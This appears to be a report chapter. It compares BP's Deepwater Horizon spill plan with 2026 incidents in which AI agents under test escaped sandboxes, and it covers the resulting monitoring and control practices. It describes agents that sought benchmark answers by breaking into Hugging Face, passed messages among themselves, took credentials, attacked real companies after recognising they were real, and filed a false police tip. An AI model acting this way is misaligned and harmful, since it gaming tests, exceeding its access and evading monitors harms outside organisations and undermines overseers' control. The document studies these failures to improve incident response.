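Unlike the FDA, which saw few of the complaints about Philips's foam before 2021, the regulator of offshore drilling had BP's entire 582-page plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and approved it. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well, exploded, and 11 workers died. Despite the plan, oil flowed from the well, nearly a mile below the surface, for 87 days.

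### What the law required

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil in Alaska. Under the Act, the operator of an offshore well must have a response plan for a "worst case discharge", meaning the largest foreseeable spill in bad weather. The plan must name someone with full authority to start removing the oil. The operator must secure, by contract or otherwise, enough private staff and equipment to deal with the worst case as far as practicable. The plan must cover training, equipment tests and unannounced drills, and the government must hold unannounced drills of its own.

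These requirements are sensible, but Congress wrote them with tankers in mind. A tanker can spill only the oil it carries, whereas a well keeps flowing until someone stops it. Neither the Act nor the detailed 1997 regulations required operators to keep equipment ready to cap a deepwater well.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that reviewed the plans, also leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the oil revenue.

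### BP's plan and the spill

BP had the regional plan, dated June 2009, and a 52-page plan for the Macondo site. The actual figures in the table come mainly from the *Final Report* (2011) of the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the spill.

| | BP's plans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worst daily flow | 162,000 barrels at this site, and up to 250,000 in the regional plan | About 62,000 barrels at first, falling to 53,000 |
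| Oil recovered from the water | Capacity of nearly 500,000 barrels a day | About 1,700 barrels a day |
| Quick way to stop a deepwater well | Only the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed | The preventer failed, and engineers built a cap during the spill |
| Wildlife at risk | Included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals | None of them lives in the Gulf |
| Wildlife expert to call | Professor Peter Lutz | He had died in 2005 |

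The worst case in BP's site plan was nearly three times the actual flow, according to a 2010 article by J. K. Bourne that UNB Libraries quotes. If BP's contractors had been able to collect oil as fast as BP claimed, they could have collected each day's oil in about three hours.

The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels came out of the well. Skimmers, the boats and devices that lift oil off the water, recovered about 3 per cent of that, which over 87 days gives the 1,700 barrels a day in the table. The response involved 835 skimmers and about 9,000 vessels. A federal judge later put the total spill at 4 million barrels, which barely changes the comparison.

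The errors about wildlife in BP's plan became famous. The Commission traced the mention of walruses to government web pages, from which text had been copied into the plan without anyone checking whether it applied to the Gulf. AP's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* also found wrong phone numbers for marine life specialists, and the campaign group PEER found that the web address for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site. Other oil companies' plans contained many of the same mistakes.

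The plan's mistaken references to a dead expert and to walruses did little to prolong the spill. They matter mainly as evidence that nobody at BP or the MMS had read the plan carefully. PEER also pointed out that the plan had no information on how to deal with a deepwater blowout, which was a far more serious gap.

### How the recovery figure got so high

BP calculated its recovery capacity using the method set out in the 1997 regulations. The method counted only 20 per cent of what a skimmer's pump could handle in 24 hours, to allow for darkness, waves and thick oil. A pump rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as 4,800 barrels a day.

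The formula leaves out how much oil the skimmer can reach. Suppose its boat moves at one knot (1,852 metres an hour), sweeps a strip 18 metres wide, and meets oil a tenth of a millimetre thick:

1. The boat covers 1,852 × 18, or about 33,300 square metres, each hour.
2. At that thickness, the strip holds about 3.3 cubic metres of oil, or 21 barrels.
3. In 12 hours of daylight, the skimmer can collect at most about 250 barrels.

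That is about a twentieth of the official figure. A bigger pump would not help, because oil that rises through a mile of water spreads over a wide area, and crews spend much of their time looking for patches thick enough to skim. The MMS could check BP's arithmetic and still not know whether the skimmers would work.

### Eighty-seven days

*Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the Oil Spill Commission's staff, calls the effort to control the well "unprecedented". BP first tried to close the blowout preventer with underwater robots. In early May it lowered a steel dome over the main leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. A tube pushed into the broken pipe collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days, less than half of one day's flow. At the end of May engineers pumped heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down, but that also failed.

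Meanwhile, the government estimated the flow at 1,000 barrels a day, then at 5,000, and kept that figure for about a month. The Commission's staff thought these low estimates had hindered the attempts to stop the well, especially the attempt that used mud. BP's own plan had included a figure 30 times higher to satisfy a regulation, but responders did not use it to plan for a larger flow.

From June BP collected far more oil through equipment fitted at the wellhead. Equipment of this kind captured about 17 per cent of all the oil, more than five times as much as the skimmers did. On 12 July crews installed a capping stack, a tall set of valves that locks onto a failed well, and on 15 July they closed the valves. BP had also started drilling a relief well on 2 May, to reach the damaged well deep underground and fill it with cement. The relief well got there in mid-September.

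### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, had described such plans a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for large oil spills, for nuclear war and for evacuating the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant. He concluded that they had no chance of working and served instead as "symbols of control, order, and stability". He called them fantasy documents.

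The phrase came from a research trip to Valdez, the Alaskan port where the oil pipeline ends. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke recalls discovering that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The pipeline's operator, Alyeska, did have a spill plan. But after ten days of fieldwork in July 1989, Clarke reported that when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, some of the aircraft and chemicals for breaking up the oil were in places such as Arizona.

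Clarke argues that a plan tends to become a fantasy document when the organisation has too little experience of the event to know what would work, but outsiders still expect it to show that it has the danger under control. A fire brigade fights fires every week and soon finds out which parts of its plan are wrong, while an oil company may never have a giant spill that would lead it to correct its plan. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, stresses the outside expectations and says that organisations plan unrealistically to reassure the various groups they answer to. Grist (2010), which interviewed Clarke soon after the Macondo blowout, presented the term more broadly, as his description of most corporate contingency plans.

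Planners facing an unfamiliar event often treat it as a bigger version of a familiar one. They assume that if ten skimmers can clean up a small spill in a harbour, a thousand should be able to clean up an enormous one at sea. They can make this assumption honestly. For the same reason, some critics expect that compulsory plans for AI incidents would be empty.

BP's skimming capacity fits Clarke's account very well, but the missing cap fits less well. Engineers built a working cap in under three months, so the problem was difficult but solvable with existing knowledge. The Commission considered a massive spill foreseeable and said that industry and government were both "completely unprepared" to contain a deepwater blowout, in a passage reprinted in IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told Congress that June that the industry concentrated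 on prevention because it was not well equipped to deal with such spills. The companies knew about this weakness, and the rules did not require them to fix it.

### What planning can do when the plan is wrong

Defenders of planning reply that the document matters less than the work of preparing it. People learn who does what, meet the people they will have to call and practise making decisions together, which helps even in an accident they never imagined. At Sioux City, the drill led Gary Brown to bring surrounding communities into the plan, and their ambulances came when he needed them.

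The Gulf response offers some support for this. Less than a month before, the Coast Guard had rehearsed a large tanker spill off New England, using much the same command structure. Officials in the region had also agreed in advance where responders could burn oil or spray it with dispersants, so they did not have to negotiate during the emergency whether to allow these methods at all. Burning removed about 5 per cent of the oil, more than skimming did.

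Only people who take part in planning learn from it. Several oil companies had used the same contractor, and their plans shared whole passages, so their own staff can't have learned much from the process. Good working relationships also could not close the well without a cap, which nobody had. A bad plan can even do harm, because a regulator that has approved one may allow drilling it would otherwise question. Clarke's critics are probably right about plans that staff write and rehearse themselves, but BP's plan was mostly paperwork.

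### A cap kept ready

In November 2010 the Interior Department told deepwater operators that to get a drilling permit, they had to show they had access to equipment for containing a blowout. A 2016 regulation made this a formal requirement. A capping stack is expensive and any one company is unlikely ever to use it, so operators share them. Two industry groups, the Marine Well Containment Company and the Helix Well Containment Group, keep the equipment for their members in the Gulf, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise*. US nuclear plants adopted a similar arrangement for spare pumps and generators after Fukushima.

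A new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), took over safety from the MMS in 2011. It has since made companies fetch the stacks and install them on the seabed.

| Drill | Equipment and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012, Marine Well Containment Company | A 100-ton stack, in about 7,000 feet of water | Passed the pressure test |
| April to May 2013, Noble Energy and the Helix group | A 73-ton stack | Passed the pressure test |
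| 7 to 10 May 2023, Beacon Offshore Energy | A stack from the Texas coast, in about 6,000 feet of water | Completed in 87 hours and 40 minutes |
| 19 to 23 May 2023, Chevron | A stack from the Texas coast, in over 6,200 feet of water | Completed in 109 hours and 45 minutes |

Offshore reports that in 2023 the companies had to lower the stack onto a simulated wellhead, connect it and raise the pressure to 12,500 pounds per square inch. Hartley writes in *Chevron’s successful deployment of a capping stack in the Gulf of Mexico* that Chevron's site was more than 500 miles from the equipment's base. BSEE engineers and inspectors watched both drills.

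These drills are much better evidence than a number in a plan, because a regulator saw the equipment work at the right depth. They were still easier than a real blowout, since no oil was rushing out of the test wellheads and crews did not have to cut away a wrecked pipe first, as they did at Macondo. BSEE called the 2012 drill unannounced, but the Interior Department had already told the public that it was coming, so the company could prepare even if it did not know the exact day.

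Even a much slower response would have made a large difference in 2010. If BP had capped the well after three weeks, at most 1.3 million barrels would have leaked, even at the highest estimated flow rate, and the other 3.6 million or so would have stayed underground.

### Stronger equipment, weaker oversight

By 2026 operators had the caps and years of practice with them, but the government was doing less to check that they were prepared. In July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The government had separated leasing from safety enforcement after the spill, and former investigators of the old system warned that recombining them could weaken oversight. Officials who want to lease more seabed now work in the same bureau as those who may have to stop the drilling,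 although the merger does not itself cancel any inspections.

Anchondo's *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026) reports that in August the Interior Department proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the Trump administration's second attempt to relax them. Companies there have had to keep a second rig close enough to drill a relief well before the sea freezes. The proposal would make that rig optional, according to Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026). In an announcement reprinted in Oil and Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, the department says it is modernising the rules while maintaining strong oversight.

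A standby rig for drilling relief wells is expensive and may sit idle all season, and a capping stack can stop a well much sooner than a relief well can. But a cap may not fit a badly damaged wellhead, and if the well is cracked lower down, closing the cap can force oil out through the surrounding rock, as engineers feared at Macondo. In those cases a relief well is the main way to stop the flow, and in the Arctic a rig that has to come from far away may arrive after the ice has formed.

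The response plans have changed least. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, dated November 2026, found that the regulations for them still date from 1997. BSEE began work on an update soon after the agency was created, but in May 2026 the proposal was stalled within the Interior Department. BSEE had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years, and its checks on preparedness had declined since 2019. Officials told GAO that they had fewer plans to oversee, different priorities and fewer staff. Fewer plans might justify lower targets, but BSEE had already lowered some targets and still missed them.

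## AI agents outside their test environments: the 2026 incidents

BP found out that its response plan did not work only after the well had started leaking. In 2026, frontier AI developers likewise learned how ready they were only after their agents had got into other organisations' computers. The damage was slight compared with the earlier cases, but the companies published enough dates to show who noticed what and how long many of the steps took.

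Developers test how well a new model can break into computers so they know what safeguards it needs. They switch off the usual safeguards during these tests to measure the model's full ability. The main protection is then a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep the agent away from other people's machines.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, on a test called ExploitGym. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got out of the test environment through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They guessed that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI said in a technical report on 26 August that the agents ran code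 on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then called Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI dates this call to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July.

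On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around its own package server. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server.

The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after it was broken into, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's server during its investigation, so it might have traced the attack anyway, but perhaps much later.

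OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, cut most of the research machines' outside connections and announced the incident the following day. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 29 July they found another version still running.

### Seven weeks of warnings

The agents had been misusing the package server since the spring, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of it several times.

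| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages on the server and reaching the internet without permission | Both continued in June |
| 27 June | An alert showed someone scanning the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
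| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity around the server | OpenAI began stopping the test that day |

A response plan could most easily have changed the decision of 27 June. Monitoring had worked, and responders knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. They had not yet discovered that agents had gained administrator rights the day before. If OpenAI had set a trigger in advance, such as any attempt by an agent to escape its sandbox, the on-call staff would have had to stop the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

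The response on 5 July was much more thorough. OpenAI saved the server's storage as evidence, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaws it had found and reported the vulnerability to the server's manufacturer. But within two days of the repaired server going online, agents used another flaw to get back on the internet. OpenAI had fixed the server and then run more agents that were inclined to look for a way out. Some of these agents had been trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet connection existed, which may have taught them to look for both.

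OpenAI says that, at the time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the messages mattered. Other employees had seen the messages in May and on 27 June. A plan that sent all such reports to one person would have given that person three warnings by 5 July.

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and check their actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also adding a protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan that sets triggers by severity and specifies who may pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart. Parts of the protocol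 were still in development in August.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after studying this incident, and the next one may look different.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July, but when it published its findings on 30 July it had reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

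These agents could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts.

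| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not stated |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
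| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic did not stop any of these attacks while they were happening, because it did not know about them. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

The transcripts survived, including the models' written reasoning, which gave Anthropic something like a cockpit voice recording. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, so in July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the training that should make a model behave as intended). In September Anthropic changed that assessment and said it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs.

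Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that its internet access was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model that had stopped by itself in the real incident continued the attack in most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

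Anthropic found no single root cause in the models' training, so it could not take corrective action in the strict sense. Instead, it hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added monitors that can block an action as it happens. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The simulation may not predict how the models would behave on the real internet.

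The monitors have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI also relies heavily on monitors that read reasoning, though its monitors also examine actions.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some involving government websites. Anthropic considered them much less serious than the four break-ins. In one, a model used a flaw to run commands on a university's server. In another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

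Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). None had been processed when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the forms were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after their practice environments failed to load.

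The August applications are the hardest to excuse. Anthropic already knew that its agents had reached real systems, and it had stopped its cybersecurity tests in July. But it did not cut live internet access for every kind of internal test until the autumn. If in July it had checked every test with a live connection, it would probably have prevented 19 of the 20 applications.

The false tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe anyone. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

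Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Because the spam filter caught the tip, this was closer to a near miss than an incident, but a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

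The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review. But the police needed only the date, the page and the text of the tip, and in July Anthropic had contacted the victims of much more complicated break-ins within three days.

By 9 October Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It had also built tools that blocked every disclosed case in its own tests.

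### Cases at Google, Meta and the UK institute

Google's Gemini guessed credentials and got into three real companies' websites during a test in May. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September, and said the model had stopped each time. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing.

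The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a separate case in its own tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Unlike the companies, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. KRDO reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, although the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How long each step took

In the table, "correction" means the first known change intended to prevent a repeat. "Not stated" means the date is missing from the published accounts cited above.

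| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 day (20 July) | Same day for blocking the test; wider security changes unfinished on 26 August |
| Anthropic's three incidents disclosed in July | 12 to 16 weeks for the oldest (April to 24 July); other dates not stated | 3 days for two organisations (27 July), longer for the third | Within 5 weeks (changes announced on 31 August) |
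| Anthropic's fourth incident | 6 to 8 months (January to August) | Less than 6 weeks (by 9 September) | Covered by the changes announced on 31 August |
| Visa applications | Not stated | Not stated; Anthropic told officials in early October | Live internet access off by 9 October |
| False murder tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 or 10 days (7 or 8 October) | 2 days at most |

The first row measures how long OpenAI took to notice its own agents. Hugging Face detected the attack within five days at most.

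In Anthropic's cases, detection took up most of the time. It accounts for 72 of the 81 or 82 days between the false tip and the call to the police, so even a perfect notification procedure would have saved at most 10 days. Prevention failed first, because nobody had checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and nobody had told the model not to submit forms. Monitoring then failed to reveal what had happened. A response plan could have set a deadline for telling victims and required a wider check in July, but it could not have started before someone noticed a problem.

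OpenAI's prevention also failed, since agents repeatedly found ways through the same server. But the company had evidence in May, June and early July, and lacked a rule for when to stop and a way to combine the warnings. A rehearsed plan could have supplied both, and a drill might have shown how long it took to shut down every copy of a model. Given the earlier warnings, the eight days in the table understate the delay. OpenAI took 22 days from the alert of 27 June to start shutting the test down for good.

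### Explanations and open questions

OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from other agents. That may explain why so many agents worked together, but it explains less well why they left the test environment at all, since models from Anthropic and Google also entered real companies' systems in tests that year.

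Both companies point out that the safeguards on their released products would have caught much of this behaviour. That should reassure customers, but developers test their newest and least understood models with those safeguards switched off.

Critics have focused on the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its August report records the advice given on 27 June without explaining it, and says a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents is continuing. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialists add that the report does not settle which standards and controls the rest of the industry should adopt.

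The speed and detail of the disclosures also drew complaints. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later and was much more informative than a hurried one could have been. Anthropic, by contrast, published within a week of finding its first incidents, then had to revise both the number of cases and its explanation. Early notice with later corrections is probably better for victims, who need to change their passwords before anyone has finished analysing a model's reasoning.

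A follow-up letter from the office of U.S. Representative Casar lists questions that it says Anthropic did not fully answer, including which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close a model came to obtaining money. (Mythos 5 had tried to pay for a phone number.) The letter also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and there was in fact a fourth.

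Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported in September finding no other cases as serious as the four. The false tip had been in Anthropic's records since July. The scan may not have covered that test, or it may have missed the tip or treated it as minor.

Both companies brought in outside investigators. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI models, on an assessment of the agents' behaviour that the two would publish themselves. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with any extension subject to both sides' agreement. These are generous terms for a voluntary inquiry, but the companies still chose their investigators. After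 an air crash, the NTSB can take custody of the wreckage without the airline's consent. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they underlined the need for independent verification.

The White House responded to those disclosures by demanding incident reports and corrective action, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). Its new AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called this "not optional", Cross writes. That does not settle whether any law already required such reports. Anthropic did not know there was anything to disclose until late September, so immediate disclosure would have brought the Philadelphia police the news then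 instead of in early October.

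## What frontier AI developers have prepared on their own

Before the White House demanded incident reports in October 2026, frontier AI developers had largely decided for themselves how to prepare for incidents. Researchers had proposed emergency measures as early as 2023, and most large developers had published safety frameworks. A week after Anthropic's October disclosures, three US agencies added more detailed advice, also voluntary.

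### Restricting a model that customers use

Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet, through computers that the developer controls or can cut off, so the developer has several ways to intervene if the model proves dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these into limits on who can use the model, how often, which functions are available and what it may be used for, plus full shutdown. The paper covers models already in use, so the table adds halting training or testing. It also adds returning to an earlier version.

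| Action | Example | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a group of accounts | Whatever those users have already obtained |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of answers per hour | Earlier harm, and further harm continues more slowly |
| Restrict functions | Filter out answers about dangerous germs | Answers the model has already given |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Decisions customers have already based on the model |
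| Return to an earlier version | Replace last week's update | Actions the newer version took, and the older one may have the same fault |
| Withdraw the model | Take it off the market or destroy it | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Halt training or testing | Stop the run and all its agents | Anything the agents did outside the test environment |

In one of the paper's scenarios, a company lets customers send its model more requests per hour, and users start building agents that were impractical before. Journalists then reveal that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team already has a plan for users who extend a model's capabilities in dangerous ways. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and tightens its other controls before lifting the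 limit several months later.

That list of exempt customers has to exist before the emergency. Otherwise the company must either leave the limit off or risk cutting off an ambulance service. The scenario also relies on journalists to detect the problem, which is a weak basis for a response plan.

Each measure has gaps that another may cover. For example, suppose 200 accounts each send 500 requests an hour, or 100,000 in all. A cap of 50 an hour per account cuts the total to 10,000, but the people behind the accounts can get back to 100,000 by opening 1,800 more. The developer therefore also needs to check who is opening accounts.

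O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to hesitate to restrict a model, because doing so costs money and may lose them customers to a less cautious rival. They recommended that companies warn customers of possible restrictions in their contracts and have a dedicated team prepare for them. These steps make restrictions easier to impose, but they do not remove the commercial pressure.

### After the weights are released

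A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama-2 from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, but it can't make people delete their copies and may not know who has them. Philips had trouble finding 15 million breathing machines, and weights, unlike those machines, can be copied. Releasing weights is in practice permanent, so the developer has to do its safety testing beforehand.

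Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them. An agent could also copy its own weights to an outside computer, where its developer could no longer shut it down. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to pay particular attention to channels that an agent could use to copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

### Ten practices for training and testing

The three agencies published their ten practices on 16 October 2026. O'Brien and colleagues had focused on models in public use, but the incidents of 2026 happened mostly during tests. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the new practices are meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

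*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls "super intelligence" (SI) the government's "now-preferred term" for AI. The term doesn't mean that a system is more intelligent than people. The agencies define an SI agent as, typically, a generative model with software that lets it use tools, and many products already on sale fit that description.

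| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitoring systems. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

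The technical controls are based on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. A company should give an agent only the access its task requires, and let it reach only approved internet addresses through a monitored gateway. Agents should communicate only through intended channels, and each test should run on machines used only for that test where possible. Before relying on these controls, the company should have people and AI systems attack them, but it should use AI attackers only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems.

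Johnson reports that the agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people could not read so much data. For example, one person spending half an hour on each of the 141,006 test records that Anthropic searched in July would need about 35 years. People can still review a sample and the most suspicious cases, and a firewall can block a connection without any judgement about the agent's intent.

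The agencies also want companies to work with independent outside auditors. According to Johnson, some critics told Congress or the press that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and asked why they did not use established security firms. OpenAI had also hired one, CrowdStrike, after the Hugging Face breach. A security firm can determine which machines an agent entered, while METR's researchers are better placed to study why it tried to enter them.

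NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, but the document is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. A shop with a customer service chatbot could use some of the advice, but guidance on shutting down a training run would not apply to it.

### Severity scores and rules for stopping

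NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set criteria for control incidents and near misses, and to score their severity. They have not yet settled on a common scale, and list severity scores among the areas for future work. They also ask for a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and the means to enforce them automatically. In a hypothetical company, the two might fit together like this:

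| Level | What the monitors detect | Immediate response | Who may approve a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent requests a forbidden website and the gateway blocks it | Record it and review it that day | The engineer running the test |
| 2 | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it | Stop the test and save its records | The head of security |
| 3 | An agent enters another organisation's computer | Stop every copy of the model and warn the computer's owner | The chief executive |

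The table rates each event separately, a weakness that Philips's complaint system shared. One blocked request means little, but 50 from the same test in an hour suggest that agents are looking for a way out. The company could add a rule that ten level 1 events in one test count as level 2.

The agencies say severity may depend on both what the agent did and how much it affected other systems. A score based on damage alone would give almost no weight to the false murder tip, which only a spam filter stopped.

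An automatic stop can take seconds, and a false alarm in an internal test usually only wastes some computing time and delays the work, so a low threshold for stopping is sensible there. It's less sensible for a model that hospitals and banks depend on, where the company may do better to restrict one function first and shut the model down only if that fails.

### Evidence and the decision to restart

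The fifth practice, on evidence, can conflict with the advice to use machines for one test only. Erasing those machines when the test ends also erases any evidence on them, so the company needs to copy logs to a separate system as the test runs. Agents must not be able to alter that system, since OpenAI's agents had read secrets belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

Copying logs continuously also means staff do not have to choose between saving evidence and stopping the agent. Hale presents evidence collection before shutdown, but a company that followed this order literally could leave an agent running inside someone else's network while staff collected the evidence.

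Under the seventh practice, a company verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume work. Agents got past OpenAI's package server again within two days of its repair, which suggests that this check has to be very thorough. A better check would have had someone attack the repaired server before agents resumed work.

Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes more sense for restarting than for stopping. Waiting for an executive to approve a restart costs money, but the agent keeps running while staff wait for approval to stop it. An engineer on duty should be as free to stop a test as a nuclear plant's shift manager is to declare an emergency.

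### Gaps that NIST's workshop identified

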